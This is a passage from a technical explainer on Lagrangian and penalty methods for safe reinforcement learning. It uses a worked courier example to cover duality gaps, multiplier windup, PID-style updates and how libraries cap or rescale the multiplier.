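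Wagner, Kanwar and Ong recommend a limit of zero for catastrophes. Slater's condition then fails, because no policy can have a cost below zero. Every λ from 200 upwards is optimal for the courier, and the update can never lower λ, because J_C(π) − 0 is never negative.

### Why the right price gives the right reward

For any λ, the highest value of the Lagrangian is at least as large as the reward of the best feasible policy, because the λ term subtracts nothing from a feasible policy's reward and may add to it. The *dual problem* is to choose the λ that makes this highest value as low as possible. The *duality gap* is the difference between that minimum and the best feasible reward. For the courier, both are 8.2, so the gap is zero.

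Paternain and colleagues proved that the duality gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and Slater's condition holds. Textbook guarantees of a zero gap don't cover this case because they apply to convex problems, and constrained reinforcement learning is not convex in the policy. Averaging two policies' action probabilities in every state doesn't usually average their total rewards.

Their proof represents each policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. Total reward and total cost are weighted sums of these frequencies. For any weighted average of two policies' frequencies, there is a third policy with exactly those frequencies, and its reward and cost are the same weighted average of theirs. The curve v(d) is therefore concave, meaning that it never dips below a straight line drawn between two of its points. The policies that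 do best at a price λ lie where a line with slope λ touches the curve from above, and if the curve did dip, no such line could touch it there.

The theorem covers all possible policies, while a neural network can represent only some. If the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within a total difference of ε in every state, Paternain and colleagues show that the dual problem's value falls short of the ideal by at most

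(B₀ + λ_ε B) ε / (1 − γ)

where B₀ bounds the reward at each step, B bounds the cost, and λ_ε is the price after tightening the limit by Bε/(1 − γ). A high price therefore requires a more accurate network. For the courier, with one decision per trip, the limit tightens by ε itself. If ε is more than 0.001, no policy meets the tightened limit, λ_ε is infinite, and the bound no longer guarantees anything.

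Paternain and colleagues also concede that most networks in the literature are not this flexible. These networks usually output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. A network that steers with one bell-shaped distribution can't pass an obstacle on the left on some trips and on the right on others, because the average of the two routes leads straight into the obstacle.

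A zero gap doesn't make the policy step easier either. Their convergence proof assumes that each policy step comes within a fixed distance of the best possible score, which ordinary reinforcement learning often can't guarantee. They tested the method on a grid with two bridges, where the agent had to avoid the shorter, unsafe one with 99% probability. When a shortest-path algorithm solved each policy step exactly, the gap effectively vanished. With a single policy-gradient step per price update, the gap shrank more slowly, but the agent still learned to cross the safe bridge. The gap grew when they made the policy treat groups of neighbouring squares alike, and with very coarse groupings the agent could not learn to succeed.

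### A case with a gap

A designer who doesn't know the exact accident rate may want the limit to hold for every rate in some range. *Robust* constrained reinforcement learning evaluates a policy by its worst-case reward and worst-case cost over that range. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the duality gap can then be greater than zero.

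The counterexample has two states. The agent earns reward in the first but must spend a minimum amount of discounted time in the second. One action keeps it in the first state. The other moves it to the second with a probability that can lie anywhere in a range, and from there it always returns. The reward is lowest when this probability is high, because the agent leaves the first state more often, but the time requirement is hardest to meet when the probability is low. Because the two worst cases differ, mixing two policies no longer necessarily mixes their worst-case rewards and times in the same proportions, and the curve of achievable rewards can have a dent.

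With a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, a discount factor of 0.5 and a requirement of 0.1, Ma and colleagues' formulas give 1.727 for the best feasible policy and 1.755 for the dual problem. The paper's numerical illustration uses a requirement of 1, which no policy can reach, but the gap also exists at attainable values like 0.1. The gap here is only about 1.6%, and Ma and colleagues note that a gap doesn't by itself prevent a Lagrangian algorithm from converging to the best policy. Other researchers had already closed the gap by letting the agent draw one deterministic policy at random at the start of each round, which replaces the dent with a straight line. Ma and colleagues object that this changes the problem, because the agent can no longer randomize action by action.

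### When the right price doesn't pick out a policy

Even a zero duality gap only guarantees that the best scores agree. At λ* = 200, the fast route scores 10 − 0.01 × 200 = 8 on the combined reward, the same as the careful route. Every mixture of the two is therefore equally good, including always taking the fast route, which causes ten times the permitted accidents. The agent always takes the fast route at λ = 199 and never takes it at λ = 201, so no value of λ makes taking the fast route 10% of the time the only best choice.

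Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) raised this objection in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in a third region between them. If the prices for the first two regions are both below 1, the agent spends half its time in the middle, which leaves too little for the other two. If one region's price is above 1 and higher than the other's, the agent stays in that region forever. If both prices equal 1, every policy scores the same.

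They argue that such ties are probably common. An ordinary decision problem always has a best policy that never randomizes, but a constrained problem often requires randomizing. The best constrained policy is always among those that score highest at λ*, so when it has to randomize, it ties with at least one policy that doesn't.

They respond by no longer looking for one fixed policy. If the algorithm keeps updating λ while the agent acts, the agent's behaviour over time satisfies the limit with probability 1 and comes close to the best average reward, even though no individual policy does both. The courier's ten-update cycle is an example. Stopping training at any point in the cycle gives a courier that either always takes the fast route or never does.

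Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore add the multiplier to the state. During training, the agent receives λ as an extra input and learns the best behaviour for many values of it. After deployment, the policy stays fixed but λ continues to change with the costs that occur, so it tracks how far the agent is over or under its allowance. In one test, the agent had to monitor four regions for 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time, and all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

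If a courier uses η = 1,000 and updates λ after every trip, a safe trip lowers λ by 1 and an accident raises it by 999. Starting from λ = 0, the courier takes the fast route until its first accident, which happens after 100 trips on average. It then takes the careful route for 800 trips before returning to the fast one. The long-run accident rate stays within the limit, but customers who order while the courier is taking the fast route face ten times the average risk. The method also depends on someone recording accidents reliably for as long as the courier is in service.

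Other remedies keep the policy fixed. For each episode, the agent could choose at random among the policies that training passed through, which gives the courier the right 10% mixture. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider this impractical because it requires storing a long sequence of neural networks. Many training programs also add a small bonus for the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, which breaks the tie. With a bonus of 0.1 times the entropy, the courier's best policy takes the fast route on exactly 10% of trips when λ is about 222. The objection therefore applies most strongly to methods that fully maximize the combined reward at each value of λ.

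### Charging only for the excess

*Exact penalty* methods avoid having to find λ* precisely. Instead of charging for every accident, they charge only for the part of the average cost that exceeds the limit:

maximize J_R(π) − κ max(0, J_C(π) − d)

where κ is a fixed coefficient. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a finite κ is enough to give this problem the same solutions as the constrained one, provided that κ is at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier. At exactly κ = 200, though, every courier policy with at least 10% fast trips scores 8.2, so κ has to be strictly larger. *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints* (2024) states its version of the condition as a strict inequality.

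The table compares three kinds of penalty for the courier.

| What the designer charges for | Coefficient | Best share of fast trips | Average reward before penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every accident | 199 | 100% | 10 |
| Every accident | 201 | 0% | 8 |
| Excess over the limit | 199 | 100% | 10 |
| Excess over the limit | 201 | 10% | 8.2 |
| Excess over the limit | 2,000,000 | 10% | 8.2 |
| Squared excess | 100,000 | 20% | 8.4 |
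| Squared excess | 1,000,000 | 11% | 8.22 |

A penalty proportional to the excess gives the right mixture at any coefficient above 200 and removes the tie. Squaring the excess makes the penalty smoother, but slight violations then incur almost no penalty, so the courier always exceeds the limit by 100/κ or, when κ is small, by as much as it can. *CSPO* (2026) notes that smooth penalties like this one typically match the constrained problem exactly only as the coefficient goes to infinity.

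A κ just above 200 is correct in theory but of little use in training. At κ = 201, always taking the fast route scores 8.191, almost the same as the best policy's 8.2, so a slightly suboptimal agent could cause ten times the permitted accidents. Ding and colleagues show that with a coefficient C of at least 2λ*, a policy whose score is within δ of the best feasible reward exceeds the limit by at most 2δ/C. At C = 400, a courier that scores within 0.1 of the best exceeds the limit by at most 0.0005 accidents per episode.

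A very large κ also causes problems. Zhang and colleagues estimate each new policy's performance from episodes that the previous policy generated, and the worst-case error of this estimate grows in proportion to κ. *CSPO* adds that large coefficients can make gradients noisier and agents too cautious. The designer therefore needs a κ above the unknown λ*, but not far above it. Zhang and colleagues suggest raising κ gradually, or normalizing the advantages so that one fixed κ works across tasks. With normalized advantages, κ is no longer measured in reward per accident, so the threshold of 200 no longer applies.

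In *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) use an exact penalty with a moving threshold. While the policy is under the limit, the penalty applies to any update that uses more than a certain fraction of the remaining allowance. They argue that an agent that reaches the limit too early may end up with a policy that is feasible but gets little reward.

All these methods depend on estimating whether the average cost exceeds the limit, which is hard when accidents are rare. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) points out that a penalty on the excess generally needs one estimate of the constraint's value and another of its gradient, and that this mismatch introduces bias. Zhang and colleagues tested their method with limits of 50 and 0.5 on the average cost of an episode, but the courier's limit is 0.001. At that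 limit, a batch of 30 episodes with a single accident has an estimated rate of 0.033, which is far too high, so the penalty applies to every batch with an accident. Batches without accidents have nothing to penalize, so in a simple policy gradient method without a critic, the updates are the same as with an ordinary penalty of κ for every accident. Any κ above 200 then pushes the courier towards always taking the careful route. To get the 10% mixture, the algorithm would have to estimate the accident rate from several thousand episodes.

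## When the multiplier keeps growing

After every round of training, the Lagrangian update adds η times the excess cost to λ. As long as any excess remains, λ keeps growing, and the agent can end up training under a maximal penalty that nobody chose.

### A limit that no policy meets

Suppose the careful route also has accidents, with probability 0.002, while the limit stays at 0.001. On the combined reward, the fast route scores 10 − 0.01λ and the careful route 8 − 0.002λ, so the courier switches to the careful route once λ passes 250. At η = 1,000, that takes 28 updates. The courier is then as safe as it can be, but its accident probability is still 0.001 above the limit, so λ keeps rising by 0.001η, or 1, at every update. After 100,000 updates, it is about 100,000.

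For a while this growth changes nothing, because the careful route is already the better choice. It does harm when a slightly safer option earns much less reward. Suppose there is also a very slow route that earns 1 and has an accident rate of 0.0019. Once λ passes 70,000, the courier takes this route, giving up seven eighths of its reward to reduce accidents by 5%, and still exceeds the limit.

A feasible limit can produce the same training records as an infeasible one for a long time. If we replace the slow route with the option to stay at the depot, which earns nothing and causes no accidents, the limit becomes feasible. The best policy then takes the careful route in half of all episodes, stays at the depot in the other half, and earns 4 on average. The multiplier that makes these two choices equally good is λ* = 8/0.002 = 4,000. λ takes about 3,800 updates to reach this value, and until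 then λ and the cost look exactly as they do in the infeasible case. After that, the cost starts to fall towards the limit and λ stops climbing. Staying at the depot is part of the right answer to the problem the designer posed, though it might look like a training failure.

A very large λ also disrupts training directly. The policy update follows the reward gradient minus λ times the cost gradient, and Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) warn in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that a large λ can change the parameters so much that learning becomes unstable. They divide the whole update by 1 + λ, which keeps the steps small but reduces the reward's weight to 1/(1 + λ). At λ = 100,000, the agent learns almost nothing except how to avoid cost, which is often easiest to do by taking no action.

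### When the limit is zero

With a limit of zero, λ can never fall, so at η = 1,000 a single accident in a batch of 30 trips permanently adds 33 to it. Even if the careful route is perfectly safe, a courier that explores by taking the fast route on 1% of trips has an average cost of 0.0001, so λ rises by 0.1 per update on average for as long as the courier keeps exploring.

Errors in estimating the cost have the same effect. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, start by requiring the discounted number of future unsafe steps to be zero from every starting state. To avoid underestimating risk, their algorithm uses the larger of two neural network estimates of that number, which will rarely be exactly zero even for a safe policy. In their experiments they relax the limit to 0.1 to prevent overly cautious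 policies. With their discount factor of 0.99, the relaxed limit accepts even an unsafe step that is certain to happen, provided it is at least 230 steps away.

Over a long enough period, a limit of zero is usually infeasible. Jang, Park and colleagues (2025) point out in *EigenSafe* that the probability of staying safe forever is typically zero in every state, unless the system can be made safe with probability 1. A courier with an accident rate of 0.002 per trip has a 13.5% chance of completing 1,000 trips without an accident, and about two chances in a billion of completing 10,000. Jang and colleagues therefore constrain how quickly the probability of having stayed safe decays. To keep the multiplier from exploding, they also let a safety margin lower it, but count the margin only up to a small constant. If that constant were zero, the multiplier could never decrease.

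### Old violations

The multiplier can also be too high because of what the policy did long ago. If the original courier needs 1,000 updates to discover its careful route, which has no accidents, λ rises by 9 per update in the meantime and reaches 9,000. Once the courier becomes careful, λ falls by only 1 per update, so it takes another 8,800 updates to get back to λ* = 200. During those updates the courier never takes the fast route, although the limit would allow it on one trip in ten.

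Stricter limits make the imbalance worse. With d = 0.0001, λ would reach 9,900 and then fall by 0.1 per update, which takes 97,000 updates. Control engineers call this accumulation *windup*. In *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022) describe the same conditions for it: a very tight limit and an unsafe starting policy.

The courier loses only 0.2 of reward per trip while it waits. An agent whose only quick way to lower its cost is to stop working loses much more, and it may also stop gathering the experience it needs to find a safe and useful policy.

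### Why cost and price cycle

Even when the limit is feasible, λ and the cost often oscillate. Stooke and colleagues explain this by treating training as a control problem in which λ is the control and the limit is the target level for the cost. The ordinary update sets λ in proportion to the sum of all past excesses. Engineers call this *integral control*, which tends to overshoot.

The courier shows why. Let p again be the share of fast trips, and suppose that the policy changes gradually, at a speed s times the advantage of the fast route at the current price:

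dp/dt = s (2 − 0.01λ)

dλ/dt = η (0.01p − 0.001)

The system is at rest when p = 0.1 and λ = 200. Writing x for p − 0.1 and combining the two equations gives

d²x/dt² = −0.0001 s η x

This equation also describes a weight on a frictionless spring. With s = 0.001 and η = 1,000, one cycle takes about 630 updates. If p starts at 0.2 and λ at 200, the accident rate swings indefinitely between 0 and 0.002, and λ between 100 and 300.

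The swings in cost and λ are a quarter of a cycle apart. λ keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost comes back down to the limit. The penalty is therefore strongest when the courier no longer needs to reduce its cost, and it drives the cost well below the limit. By the time λ has fallen back to 200, the cost is at its lowest and λ is still falling. Stooke and colleagues found this 90-degree shift between cost and multiplier in their training runs.

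Their general derivation starts from minimizing a function f(x) subject to g(x) = 0. Gradient steps on x and λ combine into

ẍ + Aẋ + α g(x) ∇g = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

where each dot stands for a rate of change over training and α is the multiplier's learning rate. The last term pulls the system towards the limit, and A acts as friction. Platt and Barr showed in 1988 that the system settles at a solution that meets the constraint if A is positive definite, meaning that there is friction in every direction, though it may oscillate on the way. The courier's reward and cost are straight lines in p, so A is zero and there is no friction at all.

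Changing the multiplier very slowly doesn't solve the problem. Stooke and colleagues note that convergence proofs have relied on a multiplier that changes more slowly than the policy, but this slow change allows many violations before the penalty takes full effect.

### The PID rule

Stooke and colleagues add friction by changing how the algorithm computes λ. Their rule uses three quantities, a standard combination known as proportional-integral-derivative or *PID* control:

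1. The current excess, Δ = J_C − d.
2. The accumulated excess, I ← max(0, I + Δ).
3. The latest increase in cost, D = max(0, J_C − previous J_C).

The new multiplier is

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D)

where the three coefficients, called gains, are settings that the designer chooses. With K_P and K_D at zero, this is the ordinary update with K_I in the role of η. The proportional term K_P Δ raises the price as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and lowers it as soon as the cost drops below. In the general equation it adds K_P ∇g∇gᵀ to the friction, which can only increase it. The derivative term reacts to a rising cost before it reaches the limit, though the analysis suggests that this term may itself cause instability.

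Stooke and colleagues tested the rule on Safety Gym tasks with PPO, a common policy gradient algorithm. In one task, a four-legged robot with 12 joints had to press buttons while avoiding hazards, with cost limits between 50 and 200 per episode. The ordinary update made costs oscillate throughout training, but a proportional gain of 1 damped the oscillations at every limit while rewards stayed good. Adding the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

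They also varied K_I over several orders of magnitude. With the ordinary update, a larger K_I shrank and eventually eliminated the oscillations, but rewards fell. At K_I = 0.1, λ jumped between extremes in response to noise, so the agent alternated between learning only from reward and learning only from cost. With a proportional term, λ stayed fairly steady and the agent could learn from reward at every update. Across four tasks, the proportional term reduced the total excess cost during training for every K_I below 0.1.

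For the courier, the gains would have to be very different. At K_P = 1, an excess of 0.009 adds only 0.009 to a price that should be about 200. With K_P = 20,000 and the same s and η as before, each swing is about half as large as the previous one. But one accident in a batch of 30 trips then raises λ by about 650 at once, and the next batch without an accident brings most of that back down. Stooke and colleagues smooth the proportional and derivative terms to cope with noisy estimates, but a courier near its limit would need an average over thousands of trips. (They also rescale the cost gradient so that the same gains work when rewards are larger or smaller.)

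Independent evidence for the PID rule is mixed. Zhang, Yang and colleagues write that it often does no better in practice than the ordinary update, citing a 2025 comparison by Spoor and colleagues.

The rule does not help with an infeasible limit either. If the safest courier still exceeds the limit by 0.001, the accumulated excess grows by 0.001 at every update, and λ grows with it. The integral term can't be left out, because Δ and D are both zero at the limit, so the whole value of λ, 200, has to come from accumulated excess.

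As a compromise, Zhang, Lin and colleagues replace the sum with a weighted average, I ← I + w(Δ − I), where w is between 0 and 1, so older values gradually count for less. (Their printed pseudocode instead lets the average only rise, which would defeat the purpose.) A constant excess then produces a constant λ of (K_P + K_I)Δ, so an infeasible limit no longer drives λ to infinity. But λ also returns to zero if the cost stays exactly at the limit. λ stays at 200 only if the courier keeps exceeding the limit by 200/(K_P + K_I). If the gains add up to 200,000, that means an accident rate twice the permitted one.

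### A separate price for every state

A constraint can also be infeasible in only some situations. A car that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If an obstacle appears 30 metres ahead, no policy can prevent a collision, although the same car may be safe for the rest of the trip.

*Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) limits the expected future cost from each starting state, rather than the average over all starting states. Each state s therefore needs its own multiplier λ(s), which a neural network outputs. The update raises λ(s) while the expected cost from s is above the limit. If every policy exceeds the limit from s, every update raises λ(s), so it goes to infinity.

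They use this divergence as a warning. In theory, λ(s) is zero where the limit doesn't affect the policy, finite where the agent is at the edge of what the limit allows, and infinite where the agent cannot meet it. In practice, they treat any value above 2 as infinite, a threshold they based on the scale of the reward and cost estimates.

In one simulation, a robot had to reach buttons among moving blocks. When blocks obstructed its path, the multiplier rose above 2, and the robot turned round and waited. After the blocks moved away, the multiplier fell to a moderate value and the robot steered round some fixed obstacles. When the path to the goal was clear, the multiplier was zero. An estimate of future cost alone can show that the robot will probably exceed the limit, but not whether another policy could stay within it.

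The method also made dangerous episodes much rarer. Ma and colleagues called an episode dangerous if more than 10% of its actions were unsafe. In 100 test episodes of the button task, their agent had 3 dangerous episodes, compared with 52 to 73 for three established algorithms that limit the average. In a second task, driving a simulated car to a series of goals, it had 8, compared with 47 to 77. The agent earned less reward than all three alternatives in both tasks, and in the car task it earned about a third less than the lowest-earning alternative.

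There is less evidence for the warning signal, since Ma and colleagues illustrate it with only one episode from each task. A high λ(s) could also mean that the agent took a long time to learn what to do in that state, or that the network generalized a high value from a similar state. Ma and colleagues reduce the first problem by not training the multiplier network until the estimated cost gets close to the limit, which keeps the worst early violations from accumulating. They acknowledge that the method still oscillates.

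### Two designs from 2026

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, borrow a technique called active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). It adds two things to the PID approach. The first is an observer, a running estimate of everything other than λ that is moving the cost, such as noise and changes in the policy. The second is a target that starts at the current cost and descends smoothly to the limit. If the cost starts at C₀ and is steady, the target after time t is

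r(t) = d + (C₀ − d)(1 + ct) e^(−ct)

where c sets the speed. Once the observer's estimate is substituted into the formula for λ, what remains is essentially a PID rule that measures excess from the moving target, with gains that depend on how fast the observer adapts. The algorithm adjusts that speed during training.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compared the three updates on two simulated driving tasks, using four standard reinforcement learning algorithms. The table shows the percentage of training during which the cost exceeded the limit.

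| Task | Algorithm | Ordinary update | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a box | PPO | 68 | 62 | 42 |
| Pushing a box | TRPO | 55 | 45 | 29 |
| Pushing a box | DDPG | 66 | 52 | 47 |
| Pushing a box | TD3 | 81 | 70 | 41 |
| Racing to goals | PPO | 81 | 72 | 47 |
| Racing to goals | TRPO | 64 | 49 | 34 |
| Racing to goals | DDPG | 71 | 72 | 68 |
| Racing to goals | TD3 | 75 | 73 | 71 |

ADRC had the lowest figure every time, though the last two differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The paper's headline claim is up to 74% fewer violations, a much larger reduction than any in the table. That figure matches a single comparison with PID on the racing task, at the best of three values for one of the gains. Across those three values, the violation rate ranged from 20% to 70%, so the method still needs tuning.

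Much of the benefit seems to come from the moving target. In one test with PPO on the racing task, removing it raised the violation rate from 33% to 65%. The moving target reduces windup because the algorithm doesn't count the excess expected at the start. This helps only if the agent learns about as fast as the target falls. With c = 0.1 per update, the algorithm would leave a total of 0.18 of the courier's excess uncounted. A courier that needs 1,000 updates to find the careful route accumulates an excess of 9, so the moving target removes only 2% of the windup.

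Zhang, Yang and colleagues work on multiplier networks like the one in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, where oscillation has an additional cause. An update that raises λ near an obstacle changes weights that the network also uses for other states, so it can raise the price in safe places nearby. Later updates can then erase a penalty that the agent still needs. Their remedy is to calculate the value that the multiplier should have at each sampled state,

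λ_target(s) = max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s))

and train the network to reproduce it. Here F(s) is the estimated excess cost from s, and ρ is a penalty coefficient. They also add a squared penalty to the policy's objective, as in the classical *augmented Lagrangian* method. The effective price at s is then already λ(s) + ρF(s) before the network has caught up. This works much like a proportional term, and Stooke and colleagues show that the squared penalty adds the same kind of friction, together with a second term that doesn't always help.

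The coefficient ρ grows by 1%, up to 5, when violations are too large for its current value. The multiplier network trains once every 200 policy steps, with a learning rate one tenth that of the other networks. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested eight algorithms on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five runs each. They report, in plots, that their method had the best overall balance of reward and cost and oscillated less than an ordinary multiplier network. The oscillations were larger when they trained their network with the usual gradient update instead. In maps of the learned multipliers, the ordinary network assigned a high risk almost everywhere when the robot moved fast, while theirs still distinguished obstacles from open ground.

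Neither design makes an infeasible limit feasible. ADRC's target ends at the original limit, so a persistent excess still accumulates. In the augmented network, a state with a permanent excess of F gets a target that rises by ρF each time. The convergence proof for the augmented network also assumes that an optimal multiplier exists. It requires the reward to be concave and the cost convex in the policy, and neural networks don't generally satisfy those two conditions.

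### What a designer should do about the growth

If no policy meets the limit, the multiplier should keep growing, because no finite penalty is high enough. Its growth rate shows how far the current policy exceeds the limit. If λ rises by 1 per update at η = 1,000, the excess is 0.001. More training at a higher penalty won't help, so the designer has to decide whether to accept an accident rate of 0.002, give the courier a safer vehicle or permission to refuse trips, or not use the courier.

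To check whether the limit is infeasible, the designer can train a second policy on cost alone. If that policy also has an accident rate of 0.002, the limit is out of reach for this network and training method. The test needs many trips, since even 10,000 would contain only about 20 accidents at that rate and about 10 at the limit. It also can't rule out a safer policy that training failed to find. If the designer has reason to believe one exists, the better response is to help the agent find it, for example by starting from a policy that is already careful.

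If the cost is well below the limit but λ is still high, the likely cause is windup. The designer can test this by lowering λ sharply and watching the cost. If a courier at λ = 9,000 stays careful when λ drops to 1,000, most of the original λ was left over from early training. If the cost jumps above the limit, the high λ was necessary. The designer should run this test in simulation, because a jump in cost means more accidents.

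If the problem is feasible and λ* is large, the multiplier needs no correction, because it is still rising toward λ*. The designer can shorten this phase by starting λ higher. If the limit is zero, the designer can either stop updating λ once violations are rare enough or choose a small positive limit and defend it as an accident rate. In every case, the training log should show how far the cost exceeds its limit alongside λ, because a capped λ levels off even when the policy still violates the limit.

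## How code caps and rescales the multiplier and the cost

The courier starts to avoid the fast route only when λ, the weight on an accident, reaches 200. In a real training program, code may cap λ, shrink the update as λ grows, or rescale the costs that λ multiplies. Some of this code only limits how far a single update can move the policy, so the courier may learn more slowly but still prefers the careful route once λ passes 200. Other code acts as a normalization cap, like the ones on M. It limits how much cost can weigh against reward, so raising λ beyond some point does not deter the agent any further.

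When OpenAI announced the benchmark in *Safety Gym*, it also released Safety Starter Agents, the code for Ray and colleagues' experiments. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023) write in *OmniSafe* that nobody has maintained this code since its release and that it depends on an obsolete version of TensorFlow. A designer starting today would more likely use OmniSafe, the library their paper introduces, or SafePO, a similar collection. Both add the Lagrangian method to PPO, the policy gradient algorithm Stooke and colleagues used.

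### Dividing by 1 + λ

For each action, OmniSafe's *The Lagrange Algorithms* gives the training signal as

A = (A_R − λ A_C) / (1 + λ)

Here A_R is the ordinary advantage, and A_C is the cost advantage, which measures how much more cost followed the action than the critic predicted. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods* contains the same calculation, and Stooke and colleagues used the same factor in all their experiments, including those with the ordinary multiplier update.

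At λ = 200, reward has a weight of 1/201, or about 0.005, and cost has a weight of about 0.995. The cost weight is still 200 times the reward weight. The fast route scores (10 − 2)/201 and the careful route scores 8/201, so they tie, as they did without the division. The division therefore limits the absolute size of the update without changing how strongly cost deters the agent.

It can even stop another cap from weakening deterrence. *Lagrangian Methods*, a tutorial for the OmniSafe library, lists a maximum gradient length among its settings. Suppose a batch contains 30 trips, half on each route. In 86% of such batches no accident happens, and the update favours the fast route by 2, the difference in reward. When λ is 200, one accident lowers the average score of the 15 fast trips by 200/15 = 13.3, so the update favours the careful route by 11.3. Over many batches, including the few with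 several accidents, the two effects cancel.

Now suppose the program shortens every update to at most 4 in these units. The update from a batch with an accident then can't exceed 4, however high λ rises, so the average update favours the fast route by at least 0.86 × 2 − 0.14 × 4 = 1.16. Any maximum below about 12 would also leave the average in favour of the fast route. The maximum limits how much the cost can deter the fast route because the reward arrives in every batch and the cost in only a few. Dividing by 201 shrinks the two updates to 0.01 and 0.056, so the maximum of 4 never applies and λ works as intended.

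The division causes a different problem if the program also rewards randomness. OmniSafe has a setting for an entropy bonus, and the factor 1/(1 + λ) in its formula applies only to the two advantages. If the program adds the bonus afterwards, the bonus stays the same size while everything else shrinks. With a bonus of 0.1 times the entropy, the courier's best share of fast trips p satisfies

ln(p / (1 − p)) = (2 − 0.01λ) / (0.1 (1 + λ))

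As λ grows, the right-hand side approaches −0.1, which corresponds to p = 47.5%. No multiplier can push the courier below that share, so it has at least 4.7 times the permitted accidents. Without the division, the courier reached 10% at λ = 222 with the same bonus. To reach 10% with the division, the designer has to reduce the bonus coefficient below about 0.0045. With a coefficient of 0.001, the courier reaches 10% at λ = 257.

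### Softmax multipliers

Roy and colleagues, who imposed up to five requirements on their video-game agents, kept updates bounded in another way. Each constraint k has a freely adjustable number z_k, and the program turns these numbers into multipliers with the softmax function:

λ_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(a₀) + Σ exp(z_j))

The sum runs over all the constraints, and a₀ is a constant. The reward's weight is the remainder, λ₀ = 1 − Σ λ_j. All the weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so no multiplier can grow without bound.

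Deterrence depends on the ratio λ_k/λ₀, which equals exp(z_k − a₀) and has no upper limit. The courier needs a ratio of 200, which requires z_k − a₀ to be about 5.3. For an accident that happens once in a million trips, the ratio has to be 2,000,000, which requires a difference of only about 14.5. The softmax therefore behaves like division by 1 + λ, with the advantage that steady growth in z_k raises the ratio exponentially. Roy and colleagues don't let z_k fall below zero, so the ratio never falls below exp(−a₀), even for a constraint that isn't binding.

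One experiment tested the softmax by requiring the agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible. After 7.5 million steps, a feasible requirement replaced this one for another 2.5 million. With ordinary multipliers, λ rose throughout the impossible phase, the critic's errors diverged and performance collapsed. The softmax kept the multiplier and the critic's errors bounded. The experiment covers only one task, but it reproduces the situation the softmax is meant for, in which the agent needs a long time to find behaviour that satisfies the constraint.

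When several constraints are violated at once, the softmax leaves almost no weight for reward. Roy and colleagues addressed this by adding a constraint that the agent reach its goal in 99% of episodes. If that constraint's multiplier is larger than λ₀, the program uses it as the weight on reward. An agent that keeps failing at its task therefore gets a higher weight on reward, which weakens deterrence by making the penalty for harm smaller relative to reward. This effect is temporary if the agent eventually succeeds. If it can succeed only by causing harm, an increase in either multiplier reduces the other's weight, and neither multiplier has a fixed ceiling.

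### A hard upper bound

OmniSafe (2023) lets the designer set an upper bound on the multiplier λ. After each update, the code clips λ to the range from zero to that bound. By default, λ has no upper bound.

Unlike the two previous devices, a bound on λ directly limits the weight of cost relative to reward. If λ can't exceed 100, the fast route scores at least 10 − 1 = 9 against 8 for the careful route, so the courier always takes the fast route and causes ten times the permitted accidents. More training won't change that. Dividing by 1 + λ doesn't help either, since it divides both scores by 101.

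A bound above λ* can reduce windup. In the earlier example, λ needed 8,800 updates to fall from 9,000 to 200. With a bound of 300, it would have needed 100. But the designer doesn't know λ* in advance, and a bound of 300 is too low if the courier also has the middle route, which earns 9 and has an accident rate of 0.002. At λ = 300, the middle route scores 8.4, the careful route 8 and the fast route 7, so the courier always takes the middle route and has twice the permitted accidents. The theoretical bound for rewards between 0 and 10, which is 10,000, would be safe but would not have prevented any of the windup.

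A different way to choose the bound starts from the reward that a designer is willing to lose. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that adapt to an unfamiliar task by using the history of their own attempts as input, while the network's parameters stay fixed. Their multiplier acts only after training. The network predicts the immediate cost of each action, ĉ, and the program multiplies the action's probability by exp(−λĉ) before rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. After each episode it updates the multiplier:

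λ ← λ + η (C − B₀) / B_max, kept between 0 and λ_max

C is the cost of the episode, B₀ the budget for it, and B_max the largest budget in that environment.

To find λ_max, Kwon and colleagues ran the agent on training tasks with fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000. They chose the largest tested value up to which the average return stayed above 75% of the return at λ = 0. This was 1 in a grid world with hidden obstacles, and 10 or 30 in two navigation tasks and in two running tasks with a hidden speed limit. They set the step size η equal to λ_max, so exceeding the budget by an amount equal to the largest possible budget raises the multiplier from zero to λ_max in one update.

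The rule is easy to interpret, but it limits deterrence most where safe behavior lowers the return most. For the original courier, the rule would accept every tested value of λ, because the careful route earns 80% of what the fast route earns. If the careful route earned 7.4 instead of 8, the courier would switch to it once λ passed 260. Kwon and colleagues tested only 100 and 300 in that range. At 300 the return would be 74% of the fast route's, so the rule would choose 100, and the courier would always take the fast route.

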